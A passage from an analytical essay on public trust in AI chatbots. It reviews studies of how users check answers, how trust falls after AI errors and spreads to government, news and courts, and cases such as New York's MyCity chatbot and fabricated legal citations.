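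Both percentages need adjusting. Biswas and Lin detected the phrases with lists of word patterns, and when they checked a small sample by hand, only about two thirds of the matches were genuine. Applying that rate would lower 31.9% to about 21%, and the ratio to 16 to 1. Users may also have seen links that are missing from the logs. Perplexity's records store sources separately from the text, and the released data contained no source for about 40% of its answers with citation-like wording. So users probably had a source to open more often than 1.33% of the time, but that figure would have to be multiplied by about 16 to reach 21%.

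The wording of an answer only weakly predicted what the user would do next. When an answer included hedges such as "possibly", the odds of checking instead of accepting were 10% higher and the odds of challenging were 4% higher, after adjusting for topic, model, length and other differences. The odds of a challenge were about twice as high after a partial refusal. But features of the answer as a whole predicted the user's response with a score of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted it with a score of 0.59. The wording was not randomly assigned, so these associations don't show that hedging causes users to check.

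### What the logs leave out

Chat logs contain only what people type into the chat. A user who looks up an answer elsewhere and finds it correct is counted as accepting it, and one who finds it wrong and comes back to complain is counted as challenging it. A user who finds it wrong and leaves without replying isn't counted at all, because Biswas and Lin could include only answers that received a reply. This also excludes everyone who asks one question, reads the answer and leaves, which is surely a very common way to use a chatbot.

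Biswas and Lin did not test the answers for accuracy, so the 28.7% includes both users who caught a real error and users who wrongly rejected a correct answer. Asking the AI "Are you sure?" also counts as checking, even though the reply comes from the system that made the claim. A high rate of questioning could mean that users are careful or that the answers were bad, and there is no way to tell which from the logs.

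The model's sorting may also contain errors. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels in a sample, but nobody has measured how many checks and challenges the model missed. And people choose which conversations to publish. They are probably more likely to share an argument with a chatbot than a request for a recipe, which may partly explain why ShareChat has the higher rate.

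### Why experience does not calibrate trust

It would be reassuring if daily use taught people how far to trust a chatbot. People do learn from errors, but only from those they notice. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, that a user checks one answer in ten without any knack for picking the bad ones, and that a check catches an error 80% of the time. Then for every 100 answers,

errors noticed = 100 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.8

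Of the ten wrong answers, one was checked, and that check had a one in five chance of missing the error. On average, 9.2 of the ten errors go unnoticed, and a user who counts every unquestioned answer as correct will estimate the chatbot's error rate at under 1%.

The assumption that users check at random is harsh but has some support, since in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were not measurably more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong. The other figures are only illustrations. Changing the error rate shows how little the user's experience changes with it:

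| Answers that are wrong | Errors noticed per 100 answers | Chance of noticing none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 | 85% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 43% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 17% |

A user who has noticed no errors in 100 answers could easily be using a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time or one that is wrong 10% of the time. At a 10% error rate, checking half of all answers would raise the number of errors noticed per 100 answers from 0.8 to 4. But the user has no particular reason to check that many, since the checks so far have mostly confirmed the answers.

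A user could get a fair estimate from the same ten checks by ignoring the 90 unchecked answers. Finding 0.8 errors in 10 checks would give an estimated error rate of 8%, which is close to the true rate. But few people keep a tally like this, and ten checks are too few for a reliable result anyway.

Some errors become obvious without checking, as when the airline passenger gets the bill or a programmer's code fails. People should therefore become better at judging when to trust AI in such areas than in history or nutrition, but they may carry the confidence earned in one area over to another. Among KFF's monthly users of AI for health, 69% thought they could tell true health information from false, compared with 51% of people who used it less often or never. Some of that extra confidence may reflect real skill. But people who miss nine errors in ten would also feel that they were good at spotting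 them, because they wouldn't know about the ones they missed.

Learning which topics a chatbot is weak on takes even longer. At the rates in the example, a user notices one error per 125 answers on average. A user who spreads questions evenly over ten topics would need about 1,250 answers to notice an average of one error per topic. At ten questions a day, that takes about four months, and the company may well have replaced the model by then.

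## Does distrust spread from one AI failure to other systems and to government?

Users miss most of a chatbot's errors, so it matters what they conclude from the few they notice. Someone who catches a wrong date could stop trusting the chatbot on history, stop trusting it altogether, or decide that AI in general is unreliable. If the chatbot belongs to a city or a tax office, they could also think less of that institution. The evidence about the first three reactions is reasonable, but the evidence about the last is thin and mostly indirect.

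### Five confident mistakes

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to track how trust changed from one answer to the next. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and a confidence percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the truth. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

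One group saw percentages that were a good guide throughout. A second group saw 10 questions with good percentages, then five on which the system was wrong but 70% to 100% confident, then 45 more with good percentages. This group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first. A comparison of each person's bets before and after the five errors showed a drop of 1.4 cents. A third group saw five right answers with low confidence instead. Their bets fell less, but they later earned 4.2 cents per question, close to the 4.0 cents earned after the confident errors and below the 5.2 cents in the first group.

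Later good answers did not restore the bets. Over the last 20 questions, people who had seen the five confident errors bet 5.3 cents on average, and those who had seen none bet 6.8. But their judgement had almost fully recovered, since they were right about the system 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the others. They could hardly have done better. Apart from the planted errors, the system was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer above 45% would misjudge only the wrong answers between 45% and 55%, so their expected score would be

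1 − 0.30 × (10 ÷ 35) ≈ 91%

A winning bet gained as much as a losing bet lost, so anyone who was right nine times in ten would earn the most by betting the full 10 cents every time. These participants judged the system about as well as anyone could, but they bet as if their judgment were less reliable.

The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. A participant who felt sure that the system was wrong could also bet 10 cents, so a low bet shows uncertainty about whether the system is right more than a belief that it is wrong. Sessions averaged about seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues accept that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. A single confident error was also not clearly enough to lower bets. The estimated drop was 0.5 cents, which could easily be chance, compared with 0.8 cents after three errors. Seven or nine errors did not lower bets further than five did.

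In another version, the system answered both maths and trivia questions but made its confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, even though a label told participants which subject each question belonged to. Some carry-over is reasonable, because the same system answered both.

### When the error comes, and how bad it is

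A single AI mistake can reduce users' trust more if it comes last. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to play either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. An AI system classified 14 images and made at most one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and was either minor or severe.

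Trust averaged 3.27 out of 5 in the minor-error groups and 3.03 in the severe-error groups. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, but was 3.35 when a minor error came last. The system got 13 of 14 images right whenever the error came, so the timing should not matter to someone who only counts errors. A single late error is very weak evidence that the system is getting worse.

Freel and colleagues report that, compared with no error, severe late errors reduced trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 points in the social media setting. Only the military drop was statistically significant, but I don't think this shows that people in the social media setting forgave the errors. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of half a point, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting. The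 participants' comments are better evidence that people forgive early errors. One moderator whose system got the first image wrong later called it a "surprisingly really good AI tool".

### Forgiving the chatbot, or avoiding the topic

Outside the laboratory, some users react more mildly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, interviewed 15 students aged 16 to 19 from schools in Shanghai, who used chatbots mainly for schoolwork. Fourteen had received bad answers, including invented references for essays and distorted accounts of obscure topics in Chinese literature and history. Most kept using the chatbot. After several bad answers, they tended to ask fewer questions of that kind, but they did not become suspicious of the product or of AI in general.

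This is close to calibrated trust, since the students doubted the chatbot on the topics where it fails. But many of them blamed bad answers on how they had asked, which leads them to discount evidence that should count against the chatbot, such as invented references, which a clumsy question doesn't excuse. The interviews are also weak evidence of how common forgiveness is, because Qiu and colleagues chose experienced users, which excluded students who gave up on chatbots after the first invented reference.

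The students also had a reason to keep using the chatbot despite its errors, since it could still save them hours of homework. The people in the betting game could only win or lose a few cents on each answer.

### From one system to the next

The best-known evidence that distrust spreads comes from *Algorithmic Transference*, in which Longoni, Cian and Kyung report 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas, whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of them read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky would be to get such calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for algorithms and 4.84 for people.

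The other studies changed the story, the participants or the agency, but they all compared an AI's failure with a person's. The effect size *d* puts the results on a common scale:

*d* = (average rating for algorithms − average rating for people) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

| What had failed | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits (Arkansas story) | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
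| Welfare payments, national sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks, rated by technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a test of AI knowledge | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Unemployment benefits, standard wording | 5.28 | 4.39 | 0.66 |
| Welfare payments, with questions on discomfort with technology | 4.69 | 4.23 | 0.32 |
| Disability benefits, compared with human oversight | 5.39 | 4.60 | 0.59 |
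| Disability benefits, participant's own state next | 5.32 | 4.77 | 0.35 |
| Family benefits, participant's own state next | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints, participant's own state next | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| Unemployment benefits, compared with companies | 5.14 | 4.46 | 0.52 |
| Police system to prevent child abuse | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

(The figure of 0.66 is calculated from the reported averages. The thirteenth study repeated the first with residents of the state in the story and found the same pattern.)

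These are mostly small to medium effects. At a *d* of 0.35, a random participant who had read about an algorithm would have about a 60% chance of giving a higher rating than one who had read about a person. The chance would be 50% if there were no difference, and about 76% at a *d* of 0.99. Failures by companies spread about as little as failures by people.

Longoni and colleagues call this pattern algorithmic transference and attribute it to how people see the two groups. In their account, people know from experience that officials differ, so they infer little about one official from another's carelessness, but they see algorithms as outsiders that are all much the same. In the study with the knowledge test, participants rated how similar the algorithms or people doing such work were to one another. The average was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. Differences in perceived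 similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the effect. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference, and the technology workers also generalised from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms.

A stronger test changed the perception directly. Some participants read that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. These participants rated the next algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who hadn't read this, and their rating no longer differed reliably from the rating for a person. The note practically told people not to generalise, but the result shows that the belief can be changed.

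Human oversight also removed the effect. When the second state's algorithm only assisted an official who made the final decision, the expected chance of error fell to 4.30, about the same as for an official alone. Agencies may be wrong to find this reassuring, because the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments also served as a human check on an AI, and they followed most of the wrong advice they asked for.

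### A missing comparison

None of the main studies includes people who read about no failure. To show that distrust spreads further from algorithms than from people, we would need to know how much each rating changed:

transference = (algorithms after a failure − algorithms before) − (people after a failure − people before)

Longoni and colleagues measured both ratings only after the failure. If people already expected algorithms to make more mistakes, the same gap would appear even if no distrust had spread. Several of the studies partly address this by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate. The note about different contractors is better evidence, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite it. Some transference is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

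The stories may also exaggerate the gap. One algorithm can plausibly calculate benefits for a whole state, but it is odd for "a person" to do so, and readers may have assumed that a single official would handle far fewer cases.

### Trust in the agency itself

Nearly all of these results concern AI systems at other agencies. In three of the studies, people also rated whether they would apply for help in their own state if it used an algorithm (or a person), on a scale where 7 meant unlikely. They were less willing to apply after reading about an algorithm's failure elsewhere than after reading about a person's. The ratings were 3.15 and 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 and 2.93 for family benefits, and 4.36 and 3.56 for consumer protection. Those who read about an algorithm's failure still leaned towards applying for both kinds of benefits.

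Only the police study asked about trust in an agency. Participants read that a system used by the police in Allegheny County had failed, then rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island to use an algorithm or a person for the same work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when the police used an algorithm and 4.02 when they used a person, the largest difference in the set. The Rhode Island police had no part in the failure, and none of the studies measured trust in an agency whose own system had failed.

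Longoni and colleagues estimate that expecting another failure accounts for only 0.36 of the 1.5 points in the police study, and for only 24% to 30% of the differences in willingness to apply. The rest could be a preference for dealing with people, which participants may have had before they read about any failure.

### Using AI without any failure

An earlier survey experiment supports that suspicion. Between July 2020 and April 2021, Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, collected 18,758 responses from Americans to one-question surveys. Some surveys asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted those in charge of an institution to do what is best for society. Others asked the same about institutions "that use Artificial Intelligence systems", without mentioning any failure.

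| Institution | Trust | Trust if it uses AI | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.20 |

The police lost 0.80 points just for using AI, so some of the 1.5-point gap in Longoni and colleagues' police study could have existed without the failure. However, the two studies asked different questions.

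Trust in government agencies rose slightly when the question mentioned AI. Collins and Jones call this result puzzling and suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. The averages fit that idea, because mentioning AI narrowed the range across the four institutions from about 1.5 points to 0.8, as if people were partly rating AI instead of the institution. Not all of the penalty is specific to AI, since trust in the police fell by about 0.5 points when the question mentioned training against implicit bias. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so few respondents would have been thinking of a machine that writes fluent answers.

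Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found a larger gain for government in Britain, but it depended on what people heard about AI. In this factorial experiment, which randomly varied parts of a scenario, 1,198 people each read three descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some described officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it and listed the advantages, and some of these added a paragraph on one of three risks: that government would come to depend on AI, that people would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

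Average trust in government was 3.21 out of 7 when officials did the work and 3.71 when AI did it and only benefits were mentioned. Mentioning any one of the three risks as well as the benefits brought trust below the level for officials. The sense of losing control was higher in every AI version than with officials, including the version that raised trust. It was 4.14 with officials, about 4.5 with benefits alone, and about 5.4 with a risk added.

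The gain in trust from describing benefits may have little to do with AI. The descriptions of officials covered how they work now, while the AI descriptions promised improvements. A promise to hire more staff and cut waiting times might have raised trust as much. The questions were also very general, such as whether the government always acts in its citizens' best interests. If a few paragraphs can move answers to such questions by half a point, the effect may not last long.

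A described risk is also different from an error that has happened. A publicised failure would probably bring the same risks to mind, especially if the victims had no way to appeal, but Wuttke and colleagues did not test that.

Most of these scenarios also involve systems that make decisions about people rather than write answers for them. This affects who notices a failure. Tammy Dobbs knew at once that she had lost 24 hours of care a week, but a shopkeeper who gets a clear, polite and wrong answer about employment law may not find out for years.

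### New York City's business chatbot

The administration of Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, released the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that businesses would break the law if they followed some of its answers. Wilkins gives two examples in *Fight City Hall*. Asked about tips, the chatbot went through some relevant information and then concluded that employers may take a share of their workers' tips. It also told store owners that they could refuse cash, although a 2020 law bans cashless stores in the city. According to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*, it also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who receive federal housing assistance.

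Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported days later that the city had left the chatbot online. Adams told the team to fix the problems, and the city changed the notice on the page. According to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city now called the chatbot "a beta product", told users always to double-check its information, and warned them not to use its responses as legal advice. The new notice was honest, but it meant that business owners couldn't rely on the chatbot to learn their legal obligations, which was its purpose.

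A year later, in March 2025, the city extended the chatbot from business questions to government services in general, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025). When the audit appeared that December, the chatbot was still in its test phase and still did not give consistently accurate answers.

In January 2026, New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, cited ending the city's business chatbot as one way to save money while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot We Caught Telling Businesses to Break the Law* (2026). TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business chatbot* reports that the chatbot had cost the city around half a million dollars, or about 0.004% of the gap. Vice reports that the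 city has since discontinued it.

The chatbot therefore stayed online for about 22 months after its errors were reported, and began covering new subjects during that time. Bad publicity was clearly not enough to end it quickly, though it probably made the chatbot an easy target for a new administration looking for its predecessor's mistakes. The city's wider handling of AI has also drawn criticism. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that by August 2026 the city had only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, describes rules the city proposed in October for companies' customer-service chatbots.

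The effect on New Yorkers' trust is unknown. Neither the audit nor the news reports include a survey of trust in the city before and after March 2024. Even with such a survey, it would be hard to separate the chatbot's effect from that of residents' other opinions of the Adams administration.

Most people who heard about the errors presumably read about them in the news, as participants in Longoni and colleagues' studies did. If those results carry over to chatbots, readers in other cities would have become more suspicious of their own city's chatbot. Longoni and colleagues say such generalising may be unwarranted, because agencies buy or build their systems separately. That argument is weaker for chatbots. New York's ran on Microsoft's Azure AI, according to Vice, and another city could buy the same service. If that city's chatbot used the same model in much the same way, New York's errors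 would be a good reason to doubt its answers too.

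## Do AI errors damage trust in news organisations, courts and science?

New York City ran the chatbot that gave its business owners wrong advice, so they could fairly blame the city. News organisations, courts and scientific journals are usually less directly at fault. The mistake comes from another company's AI system, or from one lawyer or researcher who didn't check its output, and then circulates under the institution's name. The best evidence of damage is about news. Two experiments found that people trusted news less after learning how convincing AI fakes can be, though participants in one also read slightly more news.

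### When an assistant misreports a named outlet

An AI assistant that garbles a BBC story may still name the BBC as its source. Someone who repeats the garbled version and later learns that it is false could easily blame the BBC, because they never saw the original story.

In 2025 the BBC and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults about errors in AI-generated news. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reports that 35% instinctively agreed that people should hold the news source responsible for such errors. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that people in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible.

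The share depends on the wording. In the same survey, 23% said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary caused the error. More people wanted AI providers to ensure the quality of the answers (36%) or the government or regulators to set and enforce rules (31%). People tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, so 35% is probably a high estimate.

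Ponsford writes that the survey found distorted AI answers undermine trust in publishers, but the survey measured blame rather than trust. Someone can think the BBC should fix what assistants do with its stories and still trust it as much as before. They may even hold it responsible because they expect more of it than of a chatbot.

To measure a loss of trust, researchers could show people an AI answer that credits a false claim to a named outlet, reveal the error, and compare their trust in the outlet with that of people who saw a correct answer. Such experiments are hard to find. About a fifth of the assistants' answers in the broadcasters' 2025 study had serious factual problems, but errors can lower trust only if people notice them, so the effect in ordinary use would also depend on how often they do.

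The EBU's media director, Jean Philip De Tender, fears a more general loss of trust. He argues in the EBU's press release that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". A German newspaper has tested a similar idea.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

*Süddeutsche Zeitung* is a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. In February and March 2025 it invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up, to take a short picture quiz. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results, and a 2026 presentation by Campante and colleagues gives more detail.

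The study had 17,199 participants, 94% of them subscribers. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to see three pairs of pictures and asked which pictures were AI-generated. The others saw only real pictures and were asked which countries the pictures came from. People got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, and only about one in 40 got all three right. In the country quiz, people got 88% right.

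After the AI quiz, concern about disinformation was 0.3 standard deviations higher than after the country quiz. On the scale people used, which ran from 0 to 6, this was a rise of about 0.2 points from a level that was already 5.5. Trust in news was 0.1 standard deviations lower on an index that combined six outlets and platforms. The drops for each were smaller:

| | Trust after the country quiz (0 to 3) | Change with the AI quiz | Change in standard deviations |
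|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD/ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

(The last column is calculated from the reported changes and the spread of the answers.)

These are tiny changes. The drop for *Süddeutsche Zeitung* is equivalent to about one reader in 50 rating it one point lower.

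The newspaper could also link about 6,000 participants to their reading and subscription records. Over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper's pages than those who had taken the country quiz, equivalent to about one extra visit every nine days. The difference then shrank, and after the first five days it was no longer clearly above zero. It was largest among heavy readers, who already made more than 11 visits a day. Light readers showed no increase.

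The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, about 4% of the country-quiz group had cancelled, compared with about 3% of the AI-quiz group, a reduction of roughly a third. With around 3,000 people in each group, the difference was fewer than 40 cancellations, so the true reduction could be anywhere from under a tenth to about a half.

### Why a newspaper could lose trust and gain readers

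Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which reliable news becomes scarcer and therefore more valuable. Readers want accurate information, and they use an outlet less the noisier its reports are. The model measures this noise as a variance. AI fakes add an amount Δ to the noise of an ordinary source, but a trustworthy outlet filters some of them out and lets in only a fraction α:

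noise after AI fakes = noise before + α × Δ

For an ordinary source α is 1, and for a trustworthy outlet it is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a newspaper has a noise of 1 and a social media feed has a noise of 2, and readers divide their attention in inverse proportion to noise. The newspaper then gets 67% of their attention. AI fakes add 2 to the feed's noise but only 0.5 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper catches three quarters of them (α = 0.25). The noise levels are now 1.5 for the newspaper and 4 for the feed, and the newspaper's share of attention rises to 73%. Readers are right to rely on the newspaper more, even though they are also right to trust it a little less than before.

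If the newspaper catches no more fakes than the feed does, its noise level rises to 3, the feed's rises to 4, and the newspaper's share falls to 57%. In this example, the newspaper's share grows only if it keeps out more than half of the added noise.

Some of the experiment's results fit the model well. The extra visits came mainly from people who found the AI quiz hard, who would have had the most reason to look for help. However, the researchers did not assign difficulty at random, so these people may have differed in other ways. The trust ratings fit less well. If readers believed that *Süddeutsche Zeitung* filters out fakes, their trust in it should have fallen less than their trust in TikTok, but both ratings fell by about 0.02 points. This is only weak evidence against the model, because TikTok's rating was so close to zero that it had little room to fall.

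The newspaper ran the quiz itself, so a simpler possible explanation is that readers stayed because they appreciated a newspaper that warns them about fakes. In that case, a competitor's quiz might not have helped *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

The experiment used pictures, so it is weak evidence about wrong answers in text. Most participants already paid for a newspaper and gave it nearly the highest possible trust rating, so they had a source to turn to when others looked doubtful. De Tender's worry about people who trust nothing may apply better to those without such a source.

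A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a new sample of 1,683 people, found no detectable effect on concern or trust. It was large enough to detect a rise in concern as big as the original one, which suggests that the rise had worn off, but too small to show whether the much smaller drop in trust had lasted.

The same team has since run a larger trial with deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. According to the registry entry for Campante and colleagues' *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), about 150,000 subscribers would get an email with an article and quiz on spotting such videos, an email with an ordinary article, or no email. The trial ran in September and October 2025, and the entry lists no results. The main outcomes are reading and subscribing, so the results may not show what happened to trust.

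### A similar experiment in the Netherlands

Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, also expected people to turn to journalism when they heard about AI fakes. They started from Levine's theory that people believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious. News stories about AI fakes might make people suspicious, and journalism might then reassure them because it verifies its claims.

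In June 2023, 658 Dutch adults each read one short article in the style of Nu.nl, a well-known news site. Five of the six versions covered generative AI, and these were neutral, alarmist, reassuring, hopeful or focused on what people stood to lose. The sixth was about older workers. Participants then judged whether four news pictures were real and answered questions about journalism.

On a seven-point scale, trust in journalism was 0.44 points lower after the alarmist article than after the one about older workers, and 0.35 points lower after the article that emphasised losses. The other three made no significant difference to trust. None of the five AI articles made people more uncertain about the pictures or more inclined to read or pay for journalism.

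Trust fell in both countries. The Dutch drops are about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, several times the German one, but each Dutch group had only about 110 people. For the alarmist article, the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations, with the German result at the bottom of it. Dobber and colleagues also compared five articles with the control on several measures, so one or two significant results could be chance. Both significant results came from the two negative articles, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

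The experiments measured different things, so their results on whether people turn to journalism don't necessarily conflict. Campante and colleagues recorded what readers did, while Dobber and colleagues asked people what they intended to do. A 2.5% rise in visits is far too small to detect in stated intentions with 110 people per group. Dobber's Dutch participants were also thinking about journalism in general, while Campante's German readers had a particular newspaper they liked.

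A general loss of trust would lead people to reject many true reports to avoid a few fakes. Dobber and colleagues cite estimates that disinformation makes up 1% to 6% of what people in Europe and the United States see. At 5%, a reader who becomes equally sceptical of every report will reject 19 true ones for every false one. User B made the same mistake by rejecting 20 of the AI's answers at random.

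### How invented cases reach a court

The best-known example of unchecked AI text in an official document comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT for court decisions that supported the claim, and ChatGPT made some up. When the lawyer asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. A colleague signed the brief without looking up the cases, and the airline's lawyers couldn't find them.

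In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in a case involving fake court opinions. He ruled that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Either lawyer could have found the problem in minutes with a legal database, but the work at each step relied on the previous step, which nobody had checked. The opposing side, which had a strong reason to check, was the first to do so.

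Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, according to its notes. It therefore misses invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about.

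Hicks points out that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Britain looks similar. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The rest were mixed or unclear.

### Have sanctions slowed the cases?

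They did not stop the growth for almost three years after Castel's ruling. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives Charlotin's figures for the United States: 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges.

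The number of cases then began to fall. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter.

Part of this fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database at an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Robert's figures imply that it now holds about 944 from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added around 230 of them later. If the third-quarter count is as incomplete as the December count was, the true total for that quarter could match the first quarter's. The fourth-quarter count would have to more than double to do the same, which is less likely, although the newest cases are also the most likely to be missing.

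Even if the fall is real, sanctions probably don't explain it. American courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 (19%), but in only 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9%). Referrals for professional discipline fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a penalty, but there is no sign that courts were punishing a larger share of offenders when the fall began.

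The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in Cook County, Illinois, in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the lawyer's firm to pay $49,500 over a brief with 14 misrepresented legal claims. But most people who file invented cases don't face penalties like these. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that judges in New York were not imposing big fines on people without a lawyer. That seems fair, but it limits how much fines can deter people from filing invented cases.

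A fine also deters only people who know they are taking a risk. A lawyer who believes the cases ChatGPT cites are real has no reason to think about the penalty for fake ones. Publicity about sanctions could make lawyers more suspicious, but Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted even though courts have issued standing orders on AI use and lawyers can take courses on it.

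Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The rise in AI use in 2026 fits this explanation. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people used AI and fewer invented cases reached the courts, either the tools made fewer up or users caught more of them. Sanctions may also have had some effect, since nobody knows how many cases there would have been without them.

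Invented cases are also the easiest legal error to prove, because it only requires checking whether the case exists. Hicks describes subtler mistakes, such as arguments that harm the client. A better model may cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, and a count of invented citations would not include this error.

### Invented references in research

Research papers have fewer hostile readers than court filings. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which holds published journal articles.

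Some references have always been impossible to match, because of odd formatting or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess:

invented references = unmatched references now − unmatched references expected at the old rate

| | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
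| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Nearly two thirds of the August total was in papers on PubMed Central, which had already been through journals' own checks.

This method can't show that any particular reference is invented, and something other than AI could in principle have raised the unmatched rate. But the rate was stable until late 2022, then rose sharply. It also rose more in fields whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44).

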